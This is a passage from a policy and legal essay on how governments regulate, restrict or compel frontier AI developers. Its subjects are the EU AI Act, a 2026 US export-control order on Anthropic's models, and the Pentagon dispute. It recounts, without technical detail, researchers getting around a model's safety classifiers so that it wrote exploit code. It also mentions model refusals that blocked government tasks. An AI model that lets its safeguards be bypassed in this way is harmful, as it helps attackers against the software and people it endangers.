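The European Union's AI Act deals more directly with threats to democracy. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

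Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists four risks that they should always examine. Three are familiar from the American debate: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. A developer that secretly tuned its chatbot to favour a political party would find it hard to reconcile this with its duty to reduce systemic risks. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the duties in the Act also bind companies that do not sign.

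The European Commission enforces these rules. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. When it does so, the Act becomes a form of state control, though a limited one with a legal basis and a right of appeal.

The 2026 amendment to the Act kept the main duties for general-purpose models but delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses. These uses include AI intended to influence an election or the way people vote. The rules for them will now apply from 2 December 2027, after the French presidential election due that April. They would not cover every persuasive chatbot, since a company can say it intended its product as a general assistant.

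A European government that wanted to seize a developer to stop hidden persuasion would therefore have to explain why the Commission's powers were not enough. An American government could not use the same powers, because none of the three state laws covers political manipulation. That gap does not make a takeover necessary, because a legislature able to pass a takeover law could instead require companies to disclose political instructions given to their chatbots. Such a requirement would face a First Amendment challenge because it would compel speech, but it would burden speech far less than government ownership of the chatbots would.

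### Licences, utilities and private regulators

Licensing, a much stricter measure, had industry support in 2023. In May of that year, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework built around an independent licensing body. Congress enacted neither proposal. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and maintain the ability to shut the models down, but not to obtain a licence. By 2025, Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

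Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough, an agency judges the evidence, and release without permission is illegal. This would suit the hacking threat, because the agency could delay a model's release while defenders repaired their software. But it would still miss some dangers, since Anthropic admitted that its own pre-release tests had not revealed the misconduct behind its 2026 break-ins. Licensing is even harder to apply to persuasion, because an agency that refused licences to politically biased chatbots would have to decide what counts as bias, and the president might have appointed the agency's leaders.

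Licensing already lets the state decide whether an AI system is released, so anyone who wants to nationalize a developer for safety reasons has to explain what ownership would add.

Public-utility rules address customers' dependence on a company rather than the danger of its product. American telephone companies have long had to serve customers at reasonable rates without unjust discrimination, and a regulator could hear complaints and order refunds. A similar duty for AI would stop a dominant developer from cutting off a newspaper it disliked or charging one party's campaign more than the other's. Vice President Vance complained that companies could not get Anthropic's best tools to defend themselves, and such a duty might have helped them.

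However, a duty to serve everyone conflicts with keeping a dangerous model away from most people. A regulator would need an exception for models like Mythos, with published criteria and an appeals process for people denied access. Price controls look less useful, since the cost of AI is falling so fast that a commission would struggle to keep its rates up to date. Equal access would also not change what the chatbot tells voters.

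Dean Ball, the policy analyst who objected to the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic, proposed in 2025 that private organisations do most of the regulating. A government commission would license these organisations, and each would write safety standards and certify the developers that chose to join. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. If a private regulator proved negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and all the developers it had certified would lose their protection.

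Competition between regulators could produce better standards than one slow agency would, with specialists updating them as models changed, but it could also make standards more lenient. Before 2008, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Ball relies on the threat of revocation to give developers a reason to avoid careless regulators, but the threat is credible only if the commission is willing to strip protection from several major companies at once. The scheme is also designed around misuse by customers. If a company's owner rigged its chatbot, the customers would be the victims, and protection from lawsuits over misuse would be irrelevant. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi's study.

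### Models built by public institutions

A government can also reduce its dependence on private developers by paying for a model of its own. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer. They also published the training data and methods, so outsiders can study how training shaped the model's answers. Because anyone can run it on their own machines, no company can withdraw it or secretly change its instructions.

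The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. Multiplying these two figures by six, the usual rule of thumb, gives about 6 × 10²⁴ training operations, which is about a sixteenth of California's threshold and below even the EU's. Apertus is therefore no substitute for a frontier model in finding software flaws or carrying out long tasks. It could be good enough for summarising documents, translating official notices or answering routine questions, and an election office that used it for such work would not depend on a chief executive's goodwill.

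This partly addresses Pettit's concern about domination, though private chatbots could still influence voters who don't use Apertus. A public model also needs protection from politicians. Switzerland's universities run theirs at some distance from ministers, and critics can test it for bias because the weights and data are public. A model that a ministry trained in secret and installed as the default on every citizen's phone would have neither safeguard.

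Public models are cheap compared with buying a developer, and a government can start one without anyone's consent. They deal with dependence on private suppliers better than any of the rules do. But they don't protect against hacking, and a public open-weight model as capable as Mythos would increase the danger because nobody could recall it after release.

### Emergencies, refusals and the state's own use of AI

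Most of these measures work over months. New York's 72-hour deadline is the shortest general reporting deadline among the state laws, and officials learn from a report only that something has happened. If a newly released model began helping attackers shut down hospitals on a Friday evening, a published framework and an annual audit would be of little use by Sunday. The White House's early-access scheme of June 2026 does not solve this problem, because it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

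These measures also depend on companies being somewhat willing to comply. A developer can leave the accord, stay out of Ball's scheme or treat a $1 million fine as a cost of doing business. European fines are large enough to hurt a company financially, but it can contest them in court while its model stays on the market. Both problems are grounds for giving governments the power to issue orders that take effect at once and that courts can enforce, but not for taking control of the company's shares or managers, or a copy of its weights.

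The rules are weakest where the state is the user. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The accord binds companies but not the officials who buy from them. If a government used a private model to monitor its opponents or flood voters with propaganda, the developer's auditors might find every control working as designed. Taking over the developer would make this worse by removing a supplier that could refuse. The threat can be addressed only by limits on the government itself, such as surveillance laws, independent courts and published terms for public contracts.

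## Ordering a company to restrict or withdraw a model

In June 2026 the United States issued its first known stop order, a veto over a model's release, against Anthropic. It used export control law, which Congress wrote to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably still be some way from anything dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend important software.

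Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

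At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The rule covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff.

The letter did not restrict American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

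The shutdown hurt people the government did not want to stop. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). So did companies using it to repair their software. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

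On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power to test them.

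By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Legion dropped its lawsuit once its access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether the order was legal.

### Conflicting accounts of the danger

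The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether the company refused to fix it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), quotes his account. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

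Officials also told reporters that Amazon and five other companies had reached Mythos's full hacking ability through Fable, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The report quotes a source close to Anthropic who says the company never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

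Anthropic says the technique exposed only routine defensive work. Older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same task. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the bypass gave hackers nothing they couldn't have got from another chatbot.

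The government has published no evidence to the contrary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had evaluated the risks itself and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such work. Yet Anthropic reports that researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

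Anthropic's account is more convincing because it names the models compared and explains what they could do. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, on a model it wanted to sell, and strong safeguards can still have one serious vulnerability. The government may also have had classified reasons. An independent tester with access to both sides' evidence could have settled much of the dispute in a few days, but nobody had appointed one.

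### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If an engineer shows the design of a controlled chip to a Chinese colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export", even though nothing has been sent abroad.

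Normally a company checks a published list to see whether its product needs a licence. The department can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement as soon as the company receives it. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

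Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The same section requires the government to identify those technologies through a process involving several departments and public comment, so a challenger could ask whether models like Fable 5 had gone through it. The second was a regulation against exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. It covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that imposing such a broad requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

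A more basic problem is that using a model remotely may not count as an export at all. The answer depends on what the user receives:

- The weights are the best fit for export law, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on the weights would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the bypass.
- An answer could itself be controlled technology if, for example, it explained how to build a controlled weapon. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer.
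- Access means being able to send questions and read the replies. The letter restricted this, and it is the hardest of the three to call an export.

Between 2009 and 2014 the bureau published three opinions saying that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, so it also seems to have thought the law left a gap.

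Commerce could reply that access gives away more than it seems to, because a competitor can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule does not cover the finished program. If laborious copying does not turn a program into controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a chatbot.

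Commerce therefore had a good legal argument for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling access. Congress could remove the doubt about access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but that would give officials broader power without requiring them to give a stronger justification for using it.

### What the company could challenge

The government can send an "is informed" letter without advance notice or public comment. Kessler told the committee that such a letter also does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Anthropic said its letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

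A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence or negotiate, as Anthropic did. The regulations also allow it to appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau. Anthropic would have had to ask that under secretary, Kessler, to overrule his own boss, Lutnick. The order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless Kessler suspended it.

American judges can usually strike down an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or ignores the evidence, but the 2018 act exempts export controls from that kind of review. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or lacked the legal power to act. To win on legal power, the company must show an extreme error, such as the breach of a clear and specific command in the statute. The federal appeals court in Washington set that standard in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a case about a Chinese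 textile company.

Legion therefore argued that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" and that Congress must clearly authorize a power of such economic importance. This argument did not require Legion to prove that the bypass was harmless. The Supreme Court had relied on a similar principle in February 2026, when it struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers. Legion had a serious argument, but the case was only a week old when the government lifted the order. The possibility of a lawsuit does little to restrain officials if they can switch a model off for 18 days and restore it before a judge rules.

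### Why the executive order was not a power to block

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order that set up the voluntary 30-day early-access scheme. Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

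None of this lets officials stop a release. A developer can decline to take part, and one that takes part can launch its model after 30 days even if the testers are alarmed. The order also rejects mandatory licensing. A president could not have imposed licensing by order alone, because the power to do so has to come from a statute or the Constitution.

But the order left the departments' other legal powers in place, so Lutnick could use export law. According to Fox Business, officials had also told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new system. This was an odd test, because the departments had 60 days to design the system and Anthropic launched the model after seven days. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the order had stated that it imposed no approval requirement.

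The voluntary system now looks less voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not. OpenAI had already released three of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first at the government's request, though it said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. That slightly overstates the case, since most models have come out without any such order, but a company cannot know in advance whether its own model will receive one.

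### Proposals for a power in law

Anthropic did not object to stop orders in principle. Days before it received the letter, Amodei had called for legal authority to block dangerous models. The company said in June that such a power should be "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft gives a better idea of what the company meant.

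Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the draft, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. To block a model, the government would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

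The draft infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The June case supports this criticism. To block Fable 5 under the draft, officials would have had to prove that a disaster was imminent, and they would almost certainly have failed if Haiku 4.5 could write the same attack. That would have been the right result if Anthropic's evidence was sound, but the same requirement could also protect a much more dangerous model. Testers might discover, months before anyone attempts a devastating attack, that a model can design one, and a judge might reasonably decide that the danger was grave but not yet imminent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill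 after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the backlash.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, announced on 3 September, would go much further. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", according to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*.

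*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

That reference to the government makes this the only one of these powers aimed partly at democratic stability. The other definition is far too vague for a law that can send people to prison. AI models already out-argue champion debaters, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A prosecutor could argue that existing models match people across a broad range of tasks, while a developer could name many tasks at which they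 still do worse.

Rasser, who works at a technology and security think tank, proposes something between these bills. An independent agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency could investigate for 72 hours and then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency confirmed the danger independently and gave written reasons within 30 days.

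| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Officials see a national security risk in foreign access | Commerce Department | Officials need not prove the danger to anyone first | To the department itself; very narrow review in court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A judge | On the government | To a higher court, under the usual rules |
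| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The model's capabilities, whether or not it has done harm | A new federal agency; criminal courts for punishments | No proof of harm for the ban or pause; proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction | Through the courts, unless the final law limits this |
| Rasser's agency | A credible, acute threat | An independent agency | On the government, with outside confirmation | Through the courts |

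If testers found another serious bypass on a Friday evening, officials could use an export control letter to take the model offline that night, even if they were mistaken. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have to go to a judge and prove that a catastrophe was approaching. The bypass would hardly matter under the Sanders bill, because its ban depends on how capable the model is. Rasser's agency would have until Monday evening to check the claim, which is fast for a government but slow if attackers already have the technique. His plan would work better if the agency could suspend the affected feature during those three days.

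### The June order and the proportionality test

The June order might fail in a European court before the court reached the four questions, because the order's legal basis was so hard to foresee. A company that read the bureau's own published opinions would have concluded that remote access needed no export licence.

The order had a legitimate aim if officials wanted to keep a hacking tool from foreign spies and criminals. Their motives are open to some doubt because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. In August a judge found the Pentagon's separate action against Anthropic unlawful and wrote of an attempt to "punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But that case concerned another department, and Amazon's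 report gave Commerce a real problem to investigate. Officials never said the order was meant to protect elections, so even if it was justified, it would only indirectly support the case for state control on democratic grounds.

The order served its aim poorly. It restricted foreigners, but an American criminal could also have used the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, although the bypass got around Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 already lacked some of those safeguards, which is why only vetted organisations had it. Withdrawing it did not make the bypass harder to use, and it stopped some of those organisations from repairing their software. For Fable 5, the order served its aim only if the bypass gave attackers something they could not get from other models, and the public evidence suggests the bypass did not.

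The government could also have taken milder measures, such as ordering Anthropic to fix the bypass by a deadline and watch for anyone using it, or to suspend only Fable 5 while independent testers checked Amazon's report. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to cooperate, officials had a good reason to issue a binding order, though not such a broad one. Suspending Fable 5 for a few days would have been defensible on the government's account of the danger, but an open-ended restriction on both models was not.

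The harm was large compared with any benefit the government has shown. Customers around the world lost a product their work relied on, and defenders lost their best tool for finding flaws. Some foreign users also learned not to depend on American models. Lawfare reported that Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If such users move to non-American or open-weight models, the next American stop order will protect fewer people.

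## Forcing a company to supply or change a model

The June order kept people from using a model. Sometimes a government instead wants to use a model that its developer will not supply on the government's terms. The main US law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 so that factories would put Korean War orders first. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which would not allow all lawful military uses of its model Claude. He instead excluded the company from military supply as a security risk, and two courts disagreed about whether he could.

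### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act gives the president four powers that could apply to an AI developer. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) traces the wording and history of most of them in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

| Power | Wording in the Act | Past use |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for government orders | Defence contracts "shall take priority over performance under any other contract or order" | Everyday military purchasing, including software |
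| Compelled acceptance | The president may "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by any company he finds capable | Ventilators from General Motors in 2020 |
| Allocation | The president may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on the conditions he considers necessary | Rationing copper and aluminium in the Korean War; redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic |
| Information gathering | The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" | Industry surveys; Biden's 2023 reporting rule for AI developers |

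Priority orders are routine, and the Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 a year. An agency puts a rating on its contract, and the supplier must fill that order before its unrated ones. The supplier is not liable to other customers for delays caused by a rated order. Wilfully refusing a rated order is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. For an AI developer, a rated order would mean running the government's requests first when computing capacity is short.

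Allocation goes much further, but presidents have barely used it since the Korean War, so courts have said little about its limits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, says its broad wording is the sort government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

Officials more often use the power to gather information. Newsroom America lists a November 2026 survey under the Act, covering about 500 manufacturers and the obstacles to 3D printing for defence. Biden's rule went further by requiring AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights.

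The Act also lets the government pay companies to expand production. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration turned to this funding in October 2026 to increase petrol and diesel output, though experts doubted it would lower prices. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise industries they favour.

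A less familiar part of the Act allows competitors to coordinate under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. President Trump seems to have prepared to use this part in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes his finding of a possible "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", the wording this part requires. The same part might also protect AI developers who jointly agreed to hold back their models, as OpenAI has proposed.

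Congress did not write the Act with elections in mind, but the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security put election systems in that category. A president could therefore argue that the Act permits ordering a developer to help find flaws in voter-registration software before a vote.

### An expiring law for an AI emergency

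Congress has always given the Act's main powers an end date. They were due to lapse at the end of September 2026, but on 18 September Phillips (2026) reported, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, that the Act would expire in December. The exact day may be 11 December, because DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a stopgap funding bill moved another security law's expiry to that date. As of 5 December there was no sign that Congress had passed a longer renewal. If the Act lapses, the president loses the first three powers in the table. The power to gather information lasts two years longer, and the antitrust defence is permanent.

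Trump said in September that the government already had the power to control AI threats under the Act and other national security laws. Phillips also cites experts who warn that nobody has tested these laws on frontier models.

The president's claim is more plausible when he wants a company to supply a model than when he wants it to withdraw one. If attackers were using AI to break into power companies, he could order developers to serve the companies' security teams first. Stopping a dangerous model would be harder, because the Act is meant to get things made. He might try to reserve all of a developer's computing capacity for the government, leaving none for the public. But the Act restricts attempts to control how civilians get a scarce material, and a court might conclude that the purchase was really a shutdown. Congress also keeps extending the Act at the last minute, which makes it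 hard to rely on in emergency planning.

### Three demands on one model

Rozenshtein wrote the day after Hegseth's threat, when nobody outside the Pentagon knew what it would order Anthropic to do. He considered three possibilities, in order from the government's strongest legal case to its weakest.

The easiest order to defend would have been one giving the military faster access to the Claude model Anthropic was already supplying, on the same terms. It would not have helped Hegseth, who already had access and objected to those terms.

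An order to supply Claude without its usage limits could count as an order for an existing product or for a new one. Commerce Department rules normally let a company refuse a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Some agencies believe they can order goods that a company does not ordinarily make. The General Motors order gives this view slight support, but the company was already preparing to build ventilators and never challenged the order in court. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted to grant such a power.

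The government would say that removing the limits from Claude changes the contract but leaves the model's weights the same, while Anthropic would say that it sells a service with conditions attached and offers it to nobody without them. The rules also let a company turn away a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and the Pentagon largely fits that description. However, the Commerce Department can override that rule, and the allocation power lets the president set his own conditions. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of that power arguably favours the government.

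Evidence from the later court case also helps the government. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model. Removing the limits would therefore mean deleting a clause, which does not look much like making a new product.

Forced retraining would require Anthropic to change the weights themselves so that Claude no longer refused certain work. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could respond by citing the major questions doctrine, on which Legion bases its argument that Congress must clearly authorize a power of great economic importance. That doctrine is a weak objection to priority access, because Congress plainly wanted presidents to be able to give companies orders under the Act, but it is a much better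 objection to making a company build something it has refused to build.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets judges issue orders they need to do their work. In one case a magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The Defense Production Act would be a stronger basis because it expressly lets the government compel companies, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company defeat the safeguards in its own product.

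### Retraining and free speech

A retraining order might also violate the First Amendment. If deciding what a model refuses to do is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's choice of what to print, the government would be making Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of the ways platforms select and rank posts as protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that protection extends, and the Court has not applied it to training a model.

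Other cases suggest that it matters whose views the audience thinks are being expressed. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she disagreed with. But in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) it held that the government could make law schools allow military recruiters on campus, partly because nobody would think the schools were endorsing the recruiters' views.

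Supplying a version of Claude that runs only on classified computers looks closer to hosting the military recruiters in Rumsfeld v. FAIR. The public would never read its answers, and no officer would mistake a list of targets for Anthropic's opinion. Anthropic would have a much stronger First Amendment claim if the government ordered it to retrain the public chatbot, especially to change what it tells voters about the government. The amendment would therefore offer more protection against political censorship than against military use.

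Removing the contract limits may be hard to separate from retraining the model in practice. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the court's observation that Anthropic builds refusals into Claude, and that these had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. If the Pentagon got the clause deleted, Claude might still refuse the work. The Pentagon would then need the retraining order, for which its legal case is weakest.

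A threat can succeed even if no judge rules on these questions. A company that received a DPA order would probably obey under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a court for emergency relief. Rozenshtein suspected that Hegseth was relying on the legal uncertainty and only needed Anthropic to take the threat seriously, but Anthropic did not give in.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

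In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts of the case. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than the public's and allowed, for example, offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a machine kills without a person making the decision.

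For about two years the limits caused no recorded security concern. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

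Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. A software company is well placed to judge its own product's reliability, but it has no special authority on whether the law is adequate.

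The Pentagon's main complaint was about who would decide in a crisis. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials could call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but for a commander in the middle of an operation, having to phone a supplier for permission would be the problem. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

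On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called his concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude as a product essential to national security. It is hard to see how the same software could be both essential to the military and too dangerous for it to use.

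Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

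The written justification came afterwards. Michael produced a four-page memo on 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

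### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws that define supply chain risk differently. Congress assigned challenges under each law to a different court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | Sabotage it, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
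| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
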